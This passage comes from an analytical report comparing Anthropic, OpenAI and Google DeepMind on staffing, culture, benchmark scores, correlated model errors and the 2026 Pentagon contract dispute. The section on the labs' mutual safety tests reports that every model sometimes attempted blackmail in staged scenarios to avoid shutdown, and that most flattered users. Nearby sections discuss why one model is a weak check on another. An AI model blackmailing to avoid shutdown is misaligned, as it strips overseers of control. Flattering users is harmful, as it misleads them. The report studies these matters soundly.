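| All go-to-market roles | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Roles helping customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | Not given | 12% | Not given | 7% |

The share of go-to-market roles rose by ten percentage points or more at both Anthropic and OpenAI in the year from 2025. The two companies were one point apart at the start and three points apart at the end, so they responded to growing demand in much the same way, whatever their cultures. Each also advertised ten jobs selling to government. Google DeepMind advertised almost no sales jobs, because Google already has a sales force.

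The labs differed more in what they planned to build. OpenAI had 15 job openings for a consumer device, 7 in robotics and 21 for designing its own chips. Anthropic had none for chips and seemed to be concentrating on its existing products. However, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an in-house chip team by October, when the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included it in a list of complaints about the company.

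Denain and Hutcheson warn that job openings are an unreliable guide to staffing. One advertisement may lead to ten hires or to none, and a company with few research openings may already have plenty of researchers. SignalFire (2026) looked at employees instead and found that the labs' organisation charts are becoming more like those of large technology companies. Compared with those companies, the labs have similar proportions of people in sales, marketing and design, and higher proportions in recruitment (9.2% including human resources), finance (5.1%) and law (2.3%). DiMaggio and Powell's theory would predict this convergence for companies that face the same customers, courts and investors. However, SignalFire averaged six labs together, so its figures cannot show how much the labs differ from one another.

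Nobody has published a reliable count of the people who work on safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that they might all fit on a single transatlantic flight. If that means about 350 people, they are less than 2% of the 20,900 technical staff in Zeki's data, though the two figures probably cover different companies. In 2024, when OpenAI employed well over a thousand people, its former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told *Fortune* that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of highly advanced AI and that nearly half had left within months.

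The share of a lab's staff who work on safety depends on who is counted. A narrow definition includes only researchers who study how to control advanced AI. Adding people who test models, block misuse and guard against theft could easily make the number several times as large. Shares can also mislead when companies grow. If a lab with 40 safety staff out of 200 grows to 5,000 staff with 400 in safety, the share falls from 20% to 8%, even though ten times as many people are doing the work.

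### Accounts of life inside

No survey like Chatman and Jehn's covers the labs, so the evidence on their cultures consists of interviews (mostly anonymous), a few memoirs, and the companies' descriptions of themselves. Anthropic's share sale drew most of the attention in 2026, so there is much more evidence about Anthropic than about the other two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, plays an unusually large part in its culture. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, by his own account, he spends up to 40% of his time on it. He leads through essays, long Slack memos and twice-monthly talks that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests", according to a *Washington Post* report based on interviews with more than a dozen people and quoted at length in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions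 Superintelligent AI* (2026). The *Post* also reports that staff treat it as obvious that AI will inevitably supersede humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious.

*拆解Anthropic* (2026), an admiring essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, adds that Anthropic encourages staff to challenge leaders openly and to keep project notes where colleagues can read them. This is compatible with the *Post*'s account if staff argue freely about methods but rarely about the company's basic beliefs. That would have mixed effects on safety, because staff would probably catch a flawed test quickly but might be slow to question whether the company should be building the model at all.

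The same essay portrays OpenAI as looser and attributes this to Altman's years as an investor, when he learned to place many bets at once. It reports that OpenAI at one point had about 300 internal projects. Teams that pushed hard for an idea usually got resources, and researchers had higher status than product staff. The essay relies mostly on unnamed sources, and because it explains why Anthropic was winning at the time, it could easily present every difference as a strength of Anthropic's. It also describes OpenAI becoming more like Anthropic in March 2026, when OpenAI dropped side projects, including its video generator Sora, and made coding its top priority, as Anthropic had done earlier.

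Google DeepMind's culture seems to have changed under pressure from its parent company. Three current and two former employees spoke to Nolan, and a former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Zeki's figures on departures are consistent with these interviews. In August 2026 DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis handed daily control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer.

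Anthropic also selects for belief in its mission more openly than most employers. Every candidate has a culture interview. Axios (2026) spoke to an applicant who was asked how they would feel if the company gave up AI for safety's sake and its shares became worthless. Two former employees said that earlier interviews had not included this question, which suggests that Anthropic added it as the shares became valuable. The company doesn't negotiate over pay, and in 2022 a recruiter asked Vendrov whether he would pledge to donate two-thirds of his shares. Now that the question about worthless shares is public and some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching, applicants can more easily learn what the interviewer hopes to hear, so the interview probably excludes fewer people who are only after the money.

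All three companies have become more secretive. DeepMind tightened its rules on publishing, and Vendrov describes today's Anthropic as a massive organisation "with many silos and secrets". In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had threatened to cancel departing employees' shares unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice, and Anthropic then acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also barred criticism. It said it would not enforce this against people who raised safety concerns. Agreements like these make former employees' silence hard to interpret, because it may reflect a healthy culture or a legal restriction.

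The labs' conduct in releasing models has not always matched their reputations. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026 because of Astra's hacking ability, just after Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were good enough for it not to slow down. Three months later, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised investors that the company would take "as long as is necessary" over training and release.

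### Is Anthropic's safety culture stronger?

People who follow Anthropic closely disagree sharply about its safety culture. Mowshowitz calls it "relatively strong" but still inadequate. In October Amodei defended the company's record by listing commercially costly choices, including supporting California's SB 53, blocking biological questions aggressively, delaying a model with strong hacking abilities and giving 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of these choices.

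Amodei was replying to Calvin, whose nine complaints included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the weakening of the pause commitment in February, and a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Amodei called the first four ordinary business, defended the changes to the safety framework as necessary flexibility, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the remaining three better. He also set out the theory behind the company, that a lab at the frontier can raise standards for everyone by showing that careful development also succeeds commercially. He calls this a "race to the top".

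On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

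Both sides could be right, since Anthropic could be safer than OpenAI without being safe. The statement concerns what Anthropic is building, and nearly all its signers are outsiders with little direct knowledge of how staff behave towards one another. It is therefore better evidence about the company's strategy than about its working culture. Mowshowitz argues that the disagreement depends on how hard the problems of AI safety are. In his view, Anthropic looks good if they mainly require competence and concern for the future, but the outlook is grim for every lab if they are much harder than that.

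Some critics consider Anthropic worse than its rivals. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think it "the most likely company to get everyone killed". One possible explanation is that danger depends on a lab's ability as well as its care. A careful lab that leads the field could reach a disastrous capability before a careless one that is far behind. On that view, a strong safety culture can add to the danger if it attracts talented people who would otherwise have refused to build such systems.

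### The illusion of uniqueness

Anthropic's leaders believe that it is different. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that its president, Daniela Amodei, called it "an unusual company" on the day of the listing, and that her brother said an obsession with safety had been in its "DNA from the start". Members of many organisations believe something similar. In *The Uniqueness Paradox in Organizational Stories* (1983), Joanne Martin, Martha Feldman, Mary Jo Hatch and Sim Sitkin collected stories that employees told to show what made their organisation special, and found seven types that occurred in almost identical form in a wide variety of organisations.

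One of the seven stories is about a senior person who breaks a rule. IBM employees described a young security supervisor who refused to let the chairman, Thomas Watson Jr, into a restricted area without the right badge. Watson waited while someone fetched it. Martin and her colleagues suggested that such stories spread because they deal with worries common to most workplaces, such as whether the powerful must obey the rules. The stories also let people feel that they belong to an exceptionally good institution.

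The labs' founding stories are also similar. In each, a small group sees that AI could be extremely dangerous, decides that the current leader can't be trusted with it, and concludes that it must build the technology itself. OpenAI's founders told this story about Google, and Anthropic's told it about OpenAI. Anthropic's readiness to sacrifice its business also has a precedent at OpenAI, which promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. Anthropic asks applicants to accept much the same idea in its interview question about worthless shares.

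However, similar stories do not prove that the organisations are similar. Martin and her colleagues studied what people said and did not measure how much workplaces differed. Employees at the cosmetics company Revlon told the same kind of story as those at IBM, but with a different ending. In the Revlon version, a receptionist stopped Revlon's head, Charles Revson, from taking away a sign-in sheet, and he fired her. Only the ending gives any idea of what happens to employees who enforce a rule against the boss.

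A culture can also be strong, meaning that its members agree with one another, without being distinctive. In *Notes on Anthropic*, Manthorpe compares visits to several technology companies and finds Anthropic's culture "unusually strong" even beside those of Palantir and Microsoft. This is more persuasive than praise from Anthropic's executives, but it is still one visitor's impression. Of the beliefs that the *Post* attributes to Anthropic's staff, the expectation that AI will overtake humans is also common at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while the idea that the company's own product might be conscious seems more unusual.

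People who have worked at two labs are better placed to compare them, but most chose to leave one for the other and may judge the first harshly to justify the move. This objection applies less to Jacob Coxon, who has left both OpenAI and Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research at the two companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him accusing AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and Huamani (2026) reports that his concerns covered both Anthropic and its competitors. He is only one witness, and people who resign in protest are seldom typical of their colleagues. But Axios (2026) had already reported in February that insiders at both OpenAI and Anthropic were raising the alarm, some by quitting.

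## How alike the labs' models are in ability and behaviour

Researchers who change labs find much the same technology at the new one. Every company in the comparison builds on the transformer, a kind of neural network that processes text in small pieces called tokens. In pretraining, the lab adjusts the network's weights to predict each next token in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the public internet. The lab then trains the model to act as an assistant, using example answers and ratings from people or other AI systems. After that, it trains the model on problems whose answers software can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and reinforces whatever worked. The labs also offer similar products: a chatbot for the public, an agent that writes code, and paid access to the models for other companies' software.

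The labs keep their data and many of their methods secret, so outsiders mostly have to compare the finished models. Two models built the same way could still differ in ability, or get the same score on a test while getting different questions wrong.

### How far apart the models are in ability

Artificial Analysis, a company that gives every lab's models the same tests, updated its Intelligence Index in September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 53 points each. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48, and none of the six models listed at the top was from Google DeepMind. The three leading labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are therefore less clearly separate from the others in ability than in safety scores. The third-best model with published weights scored 42, so the best such model was at most 11 points behind the leaders.

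The leading lab changes every few months. In an earlier version of the index, OpenAI scored 50, Anthropic 49 and Google 48, according to The Decoder. In June Anthropic was nearly five points ahead of any other lab, but by September OpenAI had caught up, and in November a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, entered the index in second place (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Gaps of a few points also depend on the choice of tests. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* describes a rating in which GPT-6 Astra performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the September index, which replaced one test and added another, Astra scored six points higher than Sol. Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable.

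Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows flagship models' scores and confidence intervals from Epoch AI's data up to May 2026.

| Company | Model | Score | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
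| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
| Moonshot (published weights) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

The three leading labs are about three points apart on the index, and Meta is one point further back. OpenAI's models gained about eight points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so three points is roughly three months of progress. Some of this closeness follows from the definition of a frontier lab. The index has no true zero, so a coefficient of variation would be meaningless.

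### What a gap in months means

People usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a length of time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), for example, counts the months between an open model's release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June, and GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier.

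Although GLM-5.2 lagged by only 3.4 months, it was still well below the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, which had already scored 60. Closed models improve in jumps, so an open model can match one from a few months ago and still be far below the current leader. Epoch AI's figures show the same pattern. They put the average lag in early 2026 at four months, or eight points, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, also differ by eight points.

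| Comparison | Published | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open and closed models, general ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Open and closed models, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open and closed models, hacking (British government institute) | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Open and closed models, furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

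*Estimates are Epoch AI's except where the table gives another source.*

Most of these estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the British one from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The general lag has grown slightly, but the difference between three and four months is too small to count as a trend. The longer lag in hacking seems more important for safety, because defenders have about half a year between the first closed model with a given hacking ability and an open one that anyone can alter. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

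### How often models make the same mistake

Correlated errors are mistakes that different models make on the same questions more often than chance would produce. Suppose two models each answer 80% of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both would be wrong on 4% of the questions, or 40. Each of those questions has three wrong options, so the models would give the same wrong answer a third of the time, or on about 13 questions.

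*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against an expected 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42% against an expected 13%.

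Models also tend to be wrong on the same questions in the first place. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this:

share both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found an average ρ of 0.38 among 15 current models on a hard test. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, the chance that both are wrong on the same question is then 0.04 + 0.38 × 0.16, or about 10%.

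| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Measured correlations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both models wrong | 40 | About 100 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 13 | About 60 |

The last column is only an illustration, because it combines Chen's correlation with Kim's 60%, which come from different models and questions. But it suggests that shared wrong answers could easily be four or five times as common as they would be if the models made errors independently.

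Buying from different companies removes little of this. In Kim's four-option data, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points. Raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation was associated with a rise of more than 5 points. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern with a different measure:

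similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters because accurate models often agree even when their mistakes are unrelated. Two independent models that are each right 80% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 68% of questions. Goel and colleagues also counted different wrong answers as disagreement and accounted for each model's confidence. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. They found that models' mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups.

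If that pattern holds at the frontier, the leading labs' best models should be the most alike of all. The evidence on those models is mixed:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The human figure comes from older research on other questions, so the comparison is loose.
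- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and the smallest Claude model were both wrong on 15 and gave the same wrong answer on 10, about twice the rate expected by chance. With the largest Claude model it was 6 out of 12, which could be luck.
- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored several models on 62 tasks. The weaker models' scores correlated at 0.90, but those of the best two, Claude and Gemini, correlated at only 0.12. This is the reverse of what Goel's trend would predict.

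Part of the correlation may come from differences in question difficulty, which would affect any two competent test-takers, rather than from how the labs train their models. Suppose half the questions are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and each model independently gets 40% of the other half wrong. Each model is then wrong on 20% of all questions, but both are wrong on 8%, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were independent across the whole test. That is a correlation of 0.25. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that measured sameness depends on what we count as independence, and on which models and questions we include. Differences in difficulty can't explain why models choose the same wrong option, but they may do so because that option is tempting, and it might tempt people as well.

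Errors in the tests also explain a little of Kim's 60%. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right, but such questions were rare.

### How similar the models' writing and judgement are

Many requests have no single right answer, so models could answer them in very different ways. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses from each. They converted the responses into lists of numbers that represent meaning and measured how close these were. The average similarity between two different models ranged from 71% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

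Two answers to the same request can score above 0.8 for similarity even if their ideas differ, because they have a lot else in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20–32% of such pairs did. Jiang's pairs scored above 0.8 two or three times as often, so some real sameness remained after correcting for this. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 604 of the 750 responses described time as a river. They chose this topic because Jiang had used it, and it was one of the least varied of the 12 they tried.

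Neither of these studies measured how alike people's answers would be. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) could do so in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* because their company runs a website where people highlight passages in articles. They asked 18 models to rank the sentences in 120 documents by importance. In a typical document of 70 sentences, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7 of their top 14, while two human readers shared 4.1. Much of this overlap comes from both people and models favouring sentences in certain positions. Without this preference, the models shared 2.8 sentences and the readers 0.6.

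GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 were an unusually close pair. Across all pairs of models, the median agreement beyond chance was about 2.3 times the human level, and the smallest models agreed with one another no more than people did. Agreement was about three times as high between two models from 2026 as between two from 2024. Every model had the same instruction and the readers had none, so some of the gap between models and people probably reflects the readers' different purposes. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe treated the models' choices in the same way as the readers', the agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 was half as far above the human level.

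### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each lab switched off some of the outer safeguards on its own models so that the other could see how the models behaved without them.

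The models differed most clearly in what they did when they were unsure. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined much less often and invented more answers. A lawyer looking up a case would probably prefer a refusal, while someone collecting ideas would find a refusal useless.

Other behaviour varied among OpenAI's own models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than the Claude models to help with simulated misuse, including requests about weapons and drugs, but o3 behaved about as well as the Claude models or better. Every model except o3 flattered users to some extent, for example by going along with delusional beliefs. All of the models sometimes attempted blackmail in staged scenarios to avoid being shut down. Two models from the same lab could therefore differ more in behaviour than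 two from different labs, much as American plants owned by the same firm can differ widely in management.

Each lab knew its own models better than its rival's and had designed its tests around its own, so small differences in the results mean little. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, includes mutual testing among the kinds of cooperation that could reveal one lab's blind spots, but adds that fear of competition law may discourage labs from cooperating this way. Mutual testing is less likely to reveal blind spots that both labs share.

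Later comparisons also found that models achieved similar results while working in different ways. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) gave models from the three leading labs the same 124 scientific tasks and recorded every step.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks judged successful | 88.6% | 83.9% | 89.3% |
| Errors along the way | 61 | 462 | 165 |
| Errors in using tools | 10 | 308 | 46 |
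| Errors in reasoning | 51 | 153 | 119 |

The success rates are too close to tell apart statistically, but Claude made more than seven times as many errors as GPT-5.4 and evidently recovered from most of them. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) reports that 500 of Claude Opus 5.5's 774 wrong answers on a science test were empty refusals. This may not be the same tendency to decline that OpenAI saw in Claude in 2025, because a safety filter, rather than the model's own caution, might have produced the empty replies.

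### Whether sameness makes a disaster less likely

Some people concerned about catastrophic risk think it is lucky that the labs build AI in the same way. Suppose four labs each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If the labs are so alike that either all four cause a disaster or none does, it is 10%. On this reasoning, a fifth lab with an unusual design and an independent 10% risk would raise the total from 10% to 19%, while a fifth lab just like the other four would add nothing. Safety researchers also benefit from the similarity, because a method that works on one lab's models will probably work on the other labs' models.

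The argument is strongest if a single disaster would be irreversible. If the world could recover from one lab's failure, it matters how many labs fail together. If each lab had a one-in-ten chance of failing, four independent labs would all fail in one case in 10,000, while four identical labs would all fail in one case in ten. Someone who expects to need at least one trustworthy AI system to detect or contain another's failure should therefore prefer the labs to be different.

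The calculation also assumes that each lab's own risk stays at 10% as the labs become more alike. That risk could rise if similar labs are worse at noticing one another's mistakes or if nobody tries a safer design. If the risks were fully shared, each lab's risk would have to more than triple before similarity increased the total risk. If they were only partly shared, a much smaller rise would be enough. For example, if there were an even chance that the risks were fully shared or fully independent, the total would be 22%, and a rise in each lab's risk from 10% to about 17% would cancel the benefit of similarity.

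Nobody knows how much of the risk is shared. The studies of correlated errors mostly used exam questions, which are poor evidence about catastrophes. The blackmail results suggest that some dangerous tendencies come from the way the labs all build their models. The risks of stolen weights or a rushed release depend on each lab's own security and management, so having similar models doesn't make those risks shared.

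### What sameness costs when one model checks another

The drawbacks of similarity are easier to measure. Labs and their customers increasingly use one model to check another's work, and the check fails when both make the same mistake. If two models are each right 80% of the time, the first gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. If the second model's errors were independent of the first's, it would give the same wrong answer on about 7% of those 200. With the measured correlations, it would do so on about 30%.

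Goel and colleagues found that AI judges also favour models that resemble them. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have an answer key, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. All nine judges showed the preference even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

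Adding more judges helps less than people might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculated that a panel of nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 gave the right answer, but voting could not show which one.

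Using another company's model to check a model's answers is a weak safeguard. Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 open-weight models and counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. They read each model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. When they read the judgements another way, shared mistakes rose slightly.

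A more accurate checker usually helps more, even if its errors are more correlated with those of the model it checks. Suppose the first model is wrong on 20% of questions. By the formula above, if the second model has the same error rate and the correlation is 0.26, both will be wrong on 8.2% of questions. If the second model is wrong on only 10%, both will be wrong on 6.3%, even with a correlation of 0.36. Some errors would get past any available checker. Chen found that all 67 models in a test, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems.

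### Prices and switching

When products are close substitutes, a seller that charges more than its rivals should lose customers, and prices should fall towards cost. This has only partly happened among the AI labs. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the main index at about 40% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), so Anthropic's customers were paying more for the same score. But OpenAI had also raised its price, from $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor to $10 and $50.

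Several things could keep prices up. The newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantial sellers of closed models, and a small number of sellers can avoid a price war without agreeing to. Customers may also value qualities that the index misses, or be unable to get enough computing capacity from the cheaper supplier. No published study seems to separate these causes.

The stronger pressure on prices probably comes from open models. Interconnects reports that the cost of a task falls dramatically once a freely licensed open model can do it. If so, a lab can charge extra for a new ability for roughly as long as open models take to catch up, which is about four months in general and six or seven in hacking. Labs then have to keep releasing better models to keep their prices up.

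Switching is technically easy. Chen reached all 67 models through a single reseller, OpenRouter, and many large companies already divide their work among several providers. The main difficulty is adapting software to a new model's behaviour. A company whose tools worked well with GPT-5.4 might need far more error handling for Claude Opus 4.6, even though the two models complete about as many tasks. Being able to switch protects customers against price rises, outages and the withdrawal of a model, but helps little against wrong answers. A lab that delays a release also risks losing customers, because they can soon find a similar model elsewhere.

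## The 2026 dispute over military use of AI models

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, stopped using Anthropic's models after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on what the military could do with them. The department found similar models at OpenAI, Google and xAI, which accepted contracts that let it use their models for any lawful purpose. The dispute is the best evidence so far of how the labs behave when a lot of money is at stake.

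### How four companies loosened their bans

Until then the companies had been moving in the same direction.

| Company | Date | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | January 2024 | Removed "military and warfare" from the banned uses in its usage policy, but kept a ban on developing weapons |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | Announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies analyse foreign intelligence |
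| Meta | November 2024 | Opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and contractors, as an exception to a policy that bans military use |
| Google | February 2025 | Dropped a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms |

All four changes came within about thirteen months. A shared customer, the defence department, probably explains some of this. In mid-2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each.

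Anthropic was a willing supplier to the military. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says it was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks. By January 2026 its terms for the military also allowed offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### What the department demanded and what Anthropic refused

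In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei and Emil Michael, a senior defence official, exchanged draft contract language for three months.

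On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, ordered that all its AI contracts include an "any lawful use" clause. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

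Amodei refused on 26 February. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) gave a different kind of reason for each limit. He objected to mass surveillance mainly on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's models were not reliable enough to control them. He wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the department on improving them. Better models could therefore remove his objection to the weapons while making the surveillance problem worse.

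The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. So the disagreement was largely about who decides what those words mean. Hegseth argued that a private company must not have a veto over military operations. His argument has some force, because voters can remove a government but not a supplier. But a supplier that states its limits in advance leaves the buyer free to go elsewhere, and Amodei had offered to help the department switch.

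### What the government did to Anthropic

On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that relied on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day. Michael nevertheless kept negotiating with Anthropic, and on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close here".

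Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures that month and ruled in August that they were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She found no evidence that Anthropic could alter or shut down a model once the department had it.

ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the government won the other case on 25 September, when an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and held that this could count as a risk even if the company's intentions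 were good. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress did not mean the law to cover honest, openly stated restrictions.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

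By then the department had already switched. Vincent (2026) described a fast-tracked migration in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. In early October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report published in Prensa Libre, confirmed that the department had stopped using Claude. The change took about seven months, so rivals' models could replace Claude, but not immediately. Other parts of the government had meanwhile moved closer to Anthropic, with the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly starting in April to use Mythos, the hacking model that Anthropic had held back.

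### The contract terms

None of the companies has published its full contract. The table shows what is public about three of them.

| | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General permission | Uses allowed under a policy written for the military | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Autonomous weapons | Banned | Model may not direct them independently where law or department policy requires human control | Google says it opposes them without appropriate human oversight |
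| Surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance banned | Intentional surveillance banned, including with purchased data | Google says it opposes mass surveillance |
| Safety filters | Limited monitoring that cannot block anything | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
| Company's view of how the military uses the model | None | Through its own software and security-cleared staff | Not public |

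*Google's entries come from press reports and its spokesperson.*

Less is known about xAI. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that Jeremy Lewin, a senior US official, said OpenAI and xAI had both accepted a compromise that Anthropic rejected.

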